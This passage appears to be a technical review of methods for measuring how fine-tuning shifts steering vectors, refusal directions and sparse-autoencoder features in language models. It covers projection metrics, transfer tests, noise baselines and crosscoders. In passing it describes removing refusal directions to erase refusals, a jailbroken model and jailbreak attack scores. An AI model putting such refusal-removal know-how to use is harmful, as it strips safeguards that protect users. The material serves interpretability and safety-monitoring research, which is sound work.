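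*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computes these projections for seven traits throughout training. It extracts each trait's vector once, from the starting model, and projects the average activation of every saved checkpoint onto that vector. The average is taken over 115 neutral prompts that never mention the traits.

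Vector distance ignores the average activation and compares the two vectors with each other, by angle and by length:

$$\cos(v_0,v_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lVert v_1\rVert}{\lVert v_0\rVert}.$$

Researchers most often study the refusal direction, which they usually compute as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the cosine similarity between the current and original refusal directions during instruction tuning and found that the direction changed fastest early in training. The paper interprets the absolute value of the cosine, which is risky because a completely reversed vector would count as unchanged.

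Shift alignment is the cosine between the average movement and the starting model's vector:

$$\text{shift alignment}=\cos(\bar a_1-\bar a_0,\;v_0).$$

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* to study how a model can pick up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Their $v_0$ is the change in the starting model's activations when a system message tells the model to have the trait.

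Projection shift equals shift alignment (the cosine between the movement and the steering vector) multiplied by the length of the whole movement, $\lVert\bar a_1-\bar a_0\rVert$. A movement of length 2 along the vector and a movement of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 both give a projection shift of 2. The square of the cosine is the share of the movement's squared length that lies along the vector. That share is 100% for the short movement and 4% for the long one, so most of the change from fine-tuning in the second case is perpendicular to the chosen trait's vector.

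### Two worked examples

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the starting model's average activation is (3, 0) on examples with a behavior and (1, 0) on examples without it. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). The table shows two possible effects of fine-tuning, with an equal number of examples from each group.

| | Starting model | Both groups move right | The groups turn |
|---|---|---|---|
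| Mean with the behavior | (3, 0) | (5, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Mean without it | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Steering vector | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Overall mean | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Projection shift | | 2 | 0 |
| Cosine of old and new vectors | | 1 | 0 |
| Shift alignment | | 1 | undefined |

When both groups move right, the re-extracted vector is identical to the old one, so measuring only vector distance would miss the change. But every projection has risen by 2, and examples without the behavior now lie at (3, 0), where examples with it used to be. If the behavior were flattery, the model's plain replies might now look as flattering internally as its flattering replies once did.

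When the groups rotate, the new vector is at 90 degrees to the old one but the overall mean stays where it was. Projection shift is therefore zero, and shift alignment is undefined because the mean has not moved. Projecting the two groups separately onto the old vector does show the change, since one group's projection falls from 3 to 2 and the other's rises from 1 to 2. The groups now overlap on the old axis, although the model still separates them well along another. Reporting both group projections alongside their average would catch this and takes no extra computation.

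Each quantity suits a different question:

| Quantity | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Projection shift | Have activations moved toward the trait, and how far? | Movement in other directions |
| Vector distance | Does the model still separate the two groups along the same line, and by as much? | Any movement that both groups share |
| Shift alignment | Did the average movement mostly follow this vector? | The size of the movement |

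The distance a vector moves also doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained the open model Mistral 7B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. The refusal direction rotated by about 43 degrees (a cosine of 0.737 to the original), and its length fell from 2.89 to 2.08. Mixing examples of refusals into the same training gave nearly the same rotation, with a cosine of 0.718 and a length of 2.44. The model trained without these examples complied with more harmful requests than the starting model, while the one trained with them complied with almost none.

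### Testing whether the old vector still steers

None of the three quantities shows whether the old vector still affects behavior in the fine-tuned model. The transfer test does, by steering that model with $v_0$. If $B(v)$ is how often the fine-tuned model shows the behavior when steered with $v$, and $B(0)$ is the rate without steering, the result can be scored as

$$T=\frac{B(v_0)-B(0)}{B(v_1)-B(0)}.$$

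A $T$ of 1 means the old vector works as well as the re-extracted one, and a $T$ of 0 means the old vector has no effect. If the behavior appears in 20% of replies without steering, 50% with the old vector and 60% with the re-extracted one, $T$ is 0.75. Both vectors need the same length, or the test will partly compare steering strengths. If the behavior already appears in nearly every reply, subtracting the vectors leaves more room for an effect than adding them.

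*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) applies this scoring to steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. It swaps the vectors between pretrained, chat and mathematics versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. Most swaps gave the receiving model a real part of the improvement it got from its own vectors, though some directions evidently transfer better than others.

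The result of this test depends on the layer as well as the vector. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position where a search finds the refusal direction. It therefore tries the old direction at both the old and the new layer, and the new direction at the new layer. In a version of Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on medical data, putting the old direction into the weights of the new layer cut the score of an automated jailbreak attack from 31 to 4, so the old direction could still affect the fine-tuned model at that layer.

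A large angle between the vectors doesn't mean that the old one has stopped working. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built a patch that amplifies the part of a layer's output lying along a safety direction from the starting model. They applied it to public fine-tuned models and scored the average of safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability. Two of those models had lost similar amounts in fine-tuning:

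| Fine-tuned model | Cosine of old and new refusal directions | Points lost in fine-tuning | Points regained with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 14.3 | 6.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | 0.97 | 13.8 | 0.1 |

Of the two fine-tuned models, the patch helped far more in the one whose refusal direction had rotated more. The two come from different starting models, but across all 20 fine-tuned models the rank correlation between the cosine and the patch's benefit was no stronger than about 0.3 in either direction. This weak correlation is reason enough to run the transfer test instead of inferring its result from an angle.

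A re-extracted vector can also have little effect on the model it came from. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction from the original Llama 3 8B chat model, 69% of its refusals disappeared. In the version trained on examples of refusals, removing the re-extracted direction eliminated only 6% of refusals, although that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original. For such a model, the denominator of $T$ would be close to zero and the score would be meaningless, so researchers should report both steering effects along with their ratio.

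### Choosing the layer, the token and the contrast prompts

The choice of layer can determine whether a comparison finds any change. In a jailbroken version of Qwen3.5 27B, one of the models Han and Takahashi tested, the old and new refusal directions had a cosine of exactly 1.00 at layer 28. LoRA training had changed only layers 48 to 63, so the activations at layer 28 could not differ. For several of their other models, changing the layer or the number of final tokens averaged moved the cosine by about 0.5. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* found strong change in the deeper layers of every model it tested, so a result from one middle layer may well understate the change near the output.

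To choose the layer, Nghiem and colleagues steer the starting model with candidate vectors at several layers and pick one where steering strongly affects the text but leaves it coherent. This at least ensures that the measured direction had some influence on behavior before fine-tuning. Choosing the layer before seeing the fine-tuned model's results also prevents them from searching through layers for the most striking number.

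There are two defensible ways to choose the layer for the fine-tuned model's steering vector. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado keep the layer and token position fixed across all checkpoints, so any difference in the vector must come from the weights. Searching again for the best layer in the fine-tuned model can find a behavior that has moved to a different layer, but a cosine between a vector from layer 12 and one from layer 16 then mixes the effect of training with the ordinary difference between layers. This comparison therefore also needs a baseline, the cosine between the starting model's vectors at those two layers.

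The token position determines which stage of processing the vector describes. Panickssery and colleagues measured at the answer letter, when the model has just read an answer. Nghiem and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to write one. At that point, the models have not yet produced replies that could differ.

Contrast prompts need more care in a before-and-after comparison than in ordinary steering, because fine-tuning can change how the model responds to the prompts. Nghiem and colleagues use five system messages that ask for a trait and five that ask for its opposite, each with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side. If a fine-tuned model responds less to system messages in general, the vectors re-extracted from it this way will shrink for every trait. The model would then seem to have lost its representation of honesty, for example, when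 it had only become worse at following instructions. Extracting a vector for an irrelevant trait in the same way would reveal this, because that vector would shrink too.

The contrast may also capture differences other than the named behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado take 112 harmful prompts from one test collection and 112 harmless ones from another. Their vector can therefore include differences in style between the collections, and it can mix recognizing a harmful request with refusing it. They do check that removing the vector reduces refusals in both starting models.

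### Dividing by length

The raw size of a projection shift is hard to interpret because some models have much longer activations than others. Among the models that Nghiem and colleagues compared, typical lengths differed by a factor of about 80. They therefore divide each shift by the length of the starting model's average activation:

$$\frac{\text{projection shift}}{\lVert\bar a_0\rVert}.$$

Dividing a shift by the average activation length makes models comparable. A shift of 2 is 20% of an average length of 10, but only 0.25% of an average length of 800. However, the result can depend on something irrelevant to the trait. Delisle and Tan found that one direction can hold nearly all the variance in a middle layer, which suggests that it may also account for much of an activation's length. If so, two models that move equally far along a trait would get different scores because of that direction.

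Braun uses a scale tied to the behavior itself. Let $\mu$ be the midpoint between the two group means. The position of an activation $a$ on the line through them is

$$\kappa=\frac{2\,(a-\mu)\cdot v_0}{\lVert v_0\rVert^2},$$

which is −1 at the mean without the behavior and 1 at the mean with it. In the example where both groups move right, the group without the behavior goes from −1 to 1, so fine-tuning has moved it by the whole original distance between the groups. This is easier to interpret than a percentage of total length. The scale breaks down when the group means nearly coincide, because dividing by a tiny $\lVert v_0\rVert^2$ makes any movement look enormous.

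Neither scale corrects for changes in activation length caused by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made every activation 10% longer without changing its direction, each projection and the re-extracted vector would also grow by 10%. Reporting the change in average activation length alongside the projection shift makes this effect visible.

Moving along one trait's vector also changes the projections onto other traits' vectors, because the vectors aren't perpendicular. In the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, desirable traits such as honesty had cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with undesirable ones such as power-seeking. With a cosine of −0.45, a movement of length 1 along one vector changes the projection onto the other by −0.45, so shifts on two traits may reflect a single movement. Nghiem and colleagues also project onto seven concepts with no direct bearing on safety, including verbosity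 and humor, and onto random directions. If harmlessness shifts no more than humor does, the shift is poor evidence of a change specific to harmlessness.

### What counts as a high or low cosine

A cosine needs two reference points, one for unrelated vectors and one for vectors that ought to match.

The cosine between two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives this standard deviation as about 0.020 for models with 2,560 dimensions and 0.016 for models with 4,096. At 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero.

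This baseline is too easy to beat because real activation changes aren't random directions. Blank and colleagues trained a control model on number sequences from a model with no special trait. The shift alignment between the resulting activation change and their trait vectors was about 0.1, several times the random value, even though nothing in the training should have taught those traits. A harmless fine-tune therefore gives a much better noise floor for shift alignment than the formula does. For example, the formula would treat an alignment of 0.08 as highly significant, even though it is slightly below the control's value.

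Comparing two extractions from the same model on different prompts gives a ceiling, the agreement to expect when the model has not changed. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that this ceiling depends heavily on the number of questions and the prompt format. With 200 to 500 questions in one format, repeated extractions had cosines above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 questions, vectors in the same format varied widely. When the questions stayed the same but the format changed, cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The formats differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer letter.

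If the steering vectors from a starting and a fine-tuned model have a cosine of 0.7, and both were extracted with the same few hundred prompts in one format, training has clearly changed the vector. Two such extractions from the starting model alone would have a much higher cosine. But if the prompt formats differed, even two vectors from the starting model might have had a cosine no higher than 0.7.

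Sampling noise also lowers the cosine in a predictable way. Split the contrast prompts into two halves, and let $c_0$ be the cosine between the two vectors that the halves give in the starting model, and $c_1$ the same for the fine-tuned model. If the noise in the halves is independent, then comparing the starting model's vector from one half with the fine-tuned model's vector from the other gives approximately

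$$\text{observed cosine}\approx\text{true cosine}\times\sqrt{c_0c_1}.$$

With both ceilings at 0.90, an observed cosine of 0.72 suggests a true cosine of about 0.80. The correction doesn't apply when both models are run on the same prompts, because their vectors then share much of the noise and the observed cosine can exceed the ceiling. Using the same prompts is better for detecting any change the weights made to the vector. Splitting the prompts between the models shows whether that change is large compared with the vector's dependence on the prompts.

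Changing the subject matter of the prompts can also lower the ceiling. In Gemma 3 12B, the paper on chain-of-thought faithfulness compared vectors for one behavior extracted from different sets of exam questions. The vectors from two of the sets and from the pooled data had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other. A vector from another set, taken at layer 3, aligned with none of them. The difference in layer may explain this better than the difference in questions.

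### Whether the vector is a good measuring axis

All of these calculations return a number even if the vector represents its behavior badly. Steering experiments show how often vectors do so. In tests by Braun and colleagues, steering moved Llama 2 7B Chat toward the intended answer on average, but moved it the other way on about a third of individual questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 behaviors.

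One of Braun's two predictors of reliable steering is how closely the training pairs' activation differences agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so if they point in many directions, they largely cancel and the vector is short. Braun measures this cancellation by dividing the typical length of a single difference by the length of the steering vector. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviors and above 4 for the least.

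If all the differences are equally long, the ratio is exactly 1 divided by their average cosine with the vector. A ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 means an average cosine of 0.25, or about 76 degrees. So even for a behavior that steers well, the difference between a typical pair of examples points well away from the vector meant to summarize these differences.

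A projection shift along such an average is ambiguous. Suppose that half the training pairs for "manipulation" involve lying and half involve flattery, and that lying and flattery have perpendicular directions. The steering vector is then at 45 degrees to each, so a fine-tuned model will score as more manipulative whether it has moved only toward lying or only toward flattery. Extracting a separate vector from each half of the data would distinguish the two cases.

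Braun's other predictor is how well the two groups separate when projected onto the vector. The discriminability index divides the distance between the group means by the spread within the groups:

$$d'=\frac{\lvert m_+-m_-\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2+s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the mean projections with and without the behavior, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, a $d'$ of 1 leaves about 31% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a $d'$ of 4 leaves about 2%.

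A low $d'$ is an even more direct problem for measuring than for steering. When the groups overlap heavily, an activation's position on the axis is weak evidence of whether the behavior is present, so a shift in the average position is weak evidence that the behavior has changed. A sensible first step is to compute $d'$ in the starting model, on examples not used to extract the vector, and to drop any vector with a low $d'$.

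Replacing the difference of means with a trained classifier may not solve this. Braun fitted two kinds of linear classifier to 500 activations from each group, and along the resulting axes the groups overlapped little or not at all, even for the less steerable behaviors. But a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even with random labels, so only a test on new examples would show whether these axes are better.

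The evidence that $d'$ predicts steering is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), a broader study, seems to contradict it. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as a pirate and Marie Curie. They compared each vector's separation with another model's ratings of how strongly the steered replies expressed the behavior. The correlation was −0.045, and separation explained 0.2% of the variation.

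The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the spread within each group, and groups with very different means can still overlap heavily if they are spread out. Their paper also describes separation in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in how strongly the example texts expressed the trait. The second would not measure the vector's geometry. They measured the final strength of the behavior rather than the increase that steering caused, so a behavior the model already showed would have scored well. And with 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

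Their experiments with the amount of data do support the distrust of raw separation. As they added training examples, the gap between the groups shrank while steering improved. Sampling noise would produce this pattern. With $N$ pairs, the expected squared length of the extracted vector is the true squared length plus $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the pair differences. If single differences are about four times as long as the true vector, the extracted vector is roughly 60% too long with 10 pairs and only 3% too long with 250. Comparing vector lengths before and after fine-tuning is therefore valid only if both extractions use the same number of pairs, and even then a small sample can hide a real change.

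The kind of behavior mattered more in that study than the separation did. For personality traits, steering matched or slightly beat a plain instruction, averaging 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and the instruction 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that adding a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply facts about someone's life. If so, projection onto a "Marie Curie" vector would be a poor test of whether fine-tuning had taught a model to impersonate her, however far apart the two groups of training examples were.

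## Before-and-after comparisons of ordinary fine-tuned models

Many studies take a model fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose, such as chat or math, and measure how its internals differ from the starting model's. They almost always find a difference, but most lack the controls and interventions needed to link it to the model's behavior.

### Four small fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B

Chopra started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and updated all its weights on one task at a time. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), solving math word problems (GSM8K) and refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak). The fourth, writing structured calls to software tools, had only 50. For each task, Chopra then ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same held-out examples. The table gives the cosines between the two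 models at an early and a late layer, averaged over tokens.

| Training task | Raw cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

An SAE's thresholds can produce a large gap between raw and feature cosines even when little has changed, so comparing layers is more informative than comparing the two measures. On every task, layer 22 changed more than layer 7. Much of the change came early in training. On MultiNLI, the feature cosine at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. A change this fast might mostly be an adjustment to the data's format, but Chopra didn't test this.

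Chopra took the difference between the two models' activations at every token, subtracted the average difference, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the remaining differences varied most. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of this variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%, so the change there was spread over more directions. Subtracting the average removes any movement that all tokens share, so this analysis would have missed fine-tuning that pushed every activation equally far toward some trait. Projection shift and shift alignment measure that shared movement.

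Chopra next moved 500 of the starting model's activations by one standard deviation along each direction, passed them through the SAE and counted the features that switched on or off. These flips come from a simulated change, not from the fine-tuned model's own activations. For each direction that caused unusually many flips, Chopra listed the ten features that flipped most often and had a language model sort their labels into seven categories. Computer-code features made up 40% of the list for MultiNLI at layer 22, although the task involves no code. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, but 40% of that list is only four features, and the paper doesn't compare this with the share of code features among all those active at the layer.

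Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly changes early layers, but the cosines don't support this. WildJailbreak training changed layer 7 slightly less than MultiNLI or GSM8K training did, and it changed layer 22 far more than layer 7. The analysis did list more flipped features for WildJailbreak at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10), which was not true of any other task. But the cosines are a better measure of how much each layer changed. The analysis listed ten features for each direction that passed the cutoff, so the counts only show that three directions passed at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

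Chopra trained one model per task and ran no harmless control, so the study has no noise floor for judging how unusual a feature cosine of 0.557 is. Chopra also didn't measure the models' behavior, so the study doesn't show whether any of these changes are linked to better math or more refusals.

### Using a pretrained model's SAE on its chat version

Other work compares pretrained models with the chat models built from them. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 research update, tested whether an SAE trained on one could reconstruct the activations of the other. In Mistral 7B, the pretrained model's SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own SAE, although it needed more active features per token. The update presents this as evidence that pretrained and chat models often have extremely similar activations. Transfer failed for the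 first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each model. They measured unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that an SAE's reconstruction does not capture. When chat models processed chat data, SAEs trained on the pretrained models left about 9% more variance unexplained than SAEs trained on the chat models. The Qwen SAEs transferred with almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

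They doubt that similar activations fully explain these results. When both models in a pair read the same ordinary text, the raw cosine was below 0.9 on about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. Galichin and colleagues kept only those tokens and asked whether the old SAE could still describe the chat model's activations. For a token with activation $a_0$ in the pretrained model and $a_1$ in the chat model, let $\hat a_1$ be the old SAE's reconstruction of $a_1$. The explained ratio compares two squared distances, each averaged over the tokens:

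$$\text{explained ratio}=\frac{\text{mean of }\lVert a_1-\hat a_1\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert a_1-a_0\rVert^2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the pretrained model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the old dictionary captured part of what had changed.

However, a reasonably accurate SAE is likely to get a ratio below 1 on these tokens because of how they were selected. If two activations have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 0.2. An SAE with a squared error of 0.1, or 10% of the activation's squared length, then has a ratio of 0.5. At lower cosines, the distance is larger, so the same SAE has an even lower ratio.

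On the same tokens, the overlap between the sets of features active before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active per token, about 18 stayed active at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning makes existing features activate in new contexts. Since they excluded the tokens that had changed least, a typical token probably kept more of its features than this.

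### The case that fine-tuning reuses existing features

Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal, which chat training greatly strengthens. In both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the SAE's features by how much more they activated on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, just before the reply began. The two models shared only 5 of their top 64 features. Because the SAE came from the pretrained model, the chat model was responding to harmful requests with features the pretrained model already had.

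As a causal check, they also built an approximation of the chat model's refusal direction from each set of 64 features and steered the chat model with it. The approximation from the chat model's own top features could weaken or induce refusal, while the one from the pretrained model's top features had much less effect. This ties the newly active features as a group to refusal, but not to the whole mechanism. The better approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so about three quarters of that direction's squared length was orthogonal to the approximation.

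The figure of 5 in 64 may also exaggerate the effect of training, because the two models got their prompts in different formats. The chat model got its usual chat template, and the pretrained model got the instruction followed by a line break. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show how much the format can matter in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a study of misleading hints such as "I think the answer is B". They counted how often Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer for the hinted one, using only questions that both the pretrained and the chat model answered correctly without the hint.

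| Prompt format | Pretrained model | Chat model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 0% | 48% | 40 |
| Plain text | 75% | 58% | 173 |

The pretrained model has the weakness too, and more strongly, when tested in plain text, although testing in the chat template makes it look as if chat training created it. Ranking the refusal features in the pretrained model once in each format would show how many of the top 64 change because of the format alone.

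Fine-tuning can also change the effect of a direction the model already has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step of its reasoning. They found a direction in the activations of pretrained Llama 3.1 8B that induces backtracking when used to steer a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, but not when used to steer the pretrained model itself. Training therefore seems to have changed how the rest of the model responds to this direction. A feature shift or projection shift measured at that layer could miss such a change, because the direction may be just as active as before.

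Prompting provides another kind of evidence because it changes a model's activations without changing its weights. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* identified the 100 features that shifted most when Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on worked math solutions, and the 100 that shifted most when similar solutions were put in the starting model's prompt. The two lists shared 57 features. Fine-tuning thus mostly shifted features that the right prompt could also shift in the starting model. Some of this overlap may be unrelated to math, however, because a feature with large activations can rank high after any change. Measuring the shifts caused by an unrelated prompt of the same length would provide a baseline.

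How well a direction found in a pretrained model works after fine-tuning depends on the behavior. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained classifiers to recognize true statements from the activations of pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. On the chat version's activations, these classifiers were at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the chat version, and sometimes more accurate. The pretrained model's truth direction also steered the chat version about as well as the chat version's own direction.

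The results for refusal were different. Adding the chat version's own refusal direction made it refuse all of the harmless test requests, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues conclude that chat training changes the refusal direction and that the pretrained model's direction transfers poorly. But that same direction caused refusals on 85% of harmless requests in another model, which a different group had made from the same pretrained model using supervised fine-tuning. How well the direction transfers therefore depends on the training recipe, so a comparison of one pair of models isn't enough to support a general conclusion.

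These studies make a good case that fine-tuning reuses much of what a model already has, but they can't rule out new features. An explained ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 leaves 30% to 70% of the change unexplained, measured in squared distance, and that remainder could easily include a new feature. Studies using crosscoders, which are trained on both models, have found some features that appear specific to fine-tuning.

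### LoRA adapters and the chance level

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) argues that LoRA training produces changes that existing SAEs mostly can't describe. K fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 general instruction examples, using LoRA at four different ranks. At each token, K subtracted the starting model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then trained new SAEs on these differences at six layers. K then compared each new feature with the 16,384 directions in Google's public SAE for the same layer. The cosine similarity between a new feature and its closest match averaged about 0.071. K concludes that the adapters use largely separate directions and that safety audits based on existing SAEs could miss them.

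The new features' similarity to the old ones, 0.071, was hardly higher than chance. The best match among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.067. The paper instead takes chance to be zero and treats 0.071 as slightly above it.

K's second measure has the same problem. It compares the subspaces formed by the 256 main dimensions of each SAE's directions. The average angle between the two subspaces was 74 degrees, and for two random subspaces of that size it would be about 77 degrees.

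A chance-level match could mean that LoRA learned something new, but it could also come from the SAE training. If most of the 16,384 new features rarely fired, they would have stayed close to their random starting directions and produced nearly the same result. K acknowledges that the study doesn't compare two SAEs trained separately on the starting model. This matters because Paulo and Belrose showed that even SAEs trained on identical data can share fewer than a third of their features.

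K also passed the activation differences through the public SAEs and found that the reconstruction error was larger than the differences themselves. This isn't a fair test of whether those SAEs work on a fine-tuned model, because their thresholds and constants are suited to whole activations, and encoding a difference isn't the same as encoding two activations and then subtracting. The transfer studies used whole activations, and the old SAEs worked well in most of the models tested.

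The adapters' replies to K's test prompts were identical to the starting model's, so the internal differences, though real, did not change the output on those prompts.

### Directions tracked through Olmo's training

Ai2's Olmo models come with checkpoints saved throughout training, so researchers can see when a direction changes. In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for seven kinds of harmful request, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation, across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean layer 15 activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

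The directions fell into three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and everything after chat training began. Cosines were high within each group and lower between groups. One of the clearest breaks came at the first round of supervised fine-tuning. But all seven directions changed at nearly the same times, and the average activation on harmless prompts moved along with the averages on harmful ones. Maruyama and Pace therefore attribute most of the change to a reorganization of the whole activation space. If they had tracked only the violence direction, they could easily have mistaken this for a change in how the model represents violence.

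In a steering test on the final model, adding directions from the chat-trained checkpoints strongly increased refusals. Directions from late pretraining had a modest effect, and the earliest ones mostly produced incoherent text. Subtracting the directions reduced refusals only slightly.

The post also shows how a direction can seem meaningful when it isn't. Maruyama and Pace scored each direction by how often a random harmful prompt projected further along it than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was already around 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. The direction was probably picking up on words common in the harmful dataset. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the scores at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score both before and after fine-tuning is therefore weak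 evidence that a direction has kept its meaning.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar break between pretrained and fine-tuned Olmo models in a direction related to whether the model recognizes a test. Training after the first round of supervised fine-tuning barely changed the direction, with cosines of at least 0.998 between stages. The pretrained model's direction differed more, with cosines to the later ones of 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Training strengthened this internal signal more than it strengthened the link between the signal and the model's statements about being tested.

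### Connecting a shift to a behavior

Comparing a pretrained model with its chat version can show at which layers activations changed, but chat training changes many behaviors at once. The model learns to refuse, write lists, answer at a certain length and follow a chat template, and any of these could cause a given change in activations. Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages narrows the possibilities only a little, because each stage changes both the data and the training method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of public OLMo 2 checkpoints, which it calls observational.

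In the math experiment, the 100 most shifted features accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most shifted features to zero quickly lowered math accuracy, while setting randomly chosen features to zero did little harm. This is some evidence of a causal link, but random features are a weak control. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so removing random ones hardly affects the model. A stronger control would be to remove features that are equally active on math problems but didn't shift.

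Gupta and colleagues used prompts without hints to measure how supervised fine-tuning had changed Llama 3.1 8B's average activation at layer 12, at the position where the model answers a multiple-choice question. They then added this change to the pretrained model and gave it 120 chat-format test prompts with misleading hints. The pretrained model chose the hinted answer on 18% of them without steering and 87% with it, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction of about the same length had no effect. This is strong evidence that the shift can cause the model to follow misleading hints. Steering did not fully reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, however. When the prompts had no hints, the steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

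The same experiment shows why a shift shouldn't be judged by its direction alone. Gupta and colleagues also measured the change caused by fine-tuning on general prompts that weren't multiple-choice questions. That shift had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the first shift, far above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But when they added it to the pretrained model, the model chose the hinted answer on only 28% of the prompts.

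## Dictionaries trained on both models

An SAE trained only on the starting model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning adds. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 2), and every feature responds only to the first two numbers. The feature strengths stay the same, and the whole change becomes part of the reconstruction error.

An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model would probably have a feature for the third number, but nothing would mark it as new among tens of thousands of others. Comparing that SAE with a separate one for the starting model doesn't solve the problem, because even SAEs trained on the same data learn many different features (Paulo and Belrose). Several methods therefore build a single dictionary from both models.

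### Crosscoders

A crosscoder rebuilds the activations of two models from one set of feature strengths. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed it for comparing layers as well as models. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the activations of the starting and fine-tuned models on the same token. The crosscoder computes

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(E_0a_0+E_1a_1+b\bigr),\qquad \hat a_m=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{(m)}+b^{(m)},$$

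where $m$ is 0 or 1, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the encoder matrices. Each feature has one strength $f_i$ per token but two decoder directions, $d_i^{(0)}$ for the starting model and $d_i^{(1)}$ for the fine-tuned one. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m}\lVert a_m-\hat a_m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\bigl(\lVert d_i^{(0)}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert\bigr).$$

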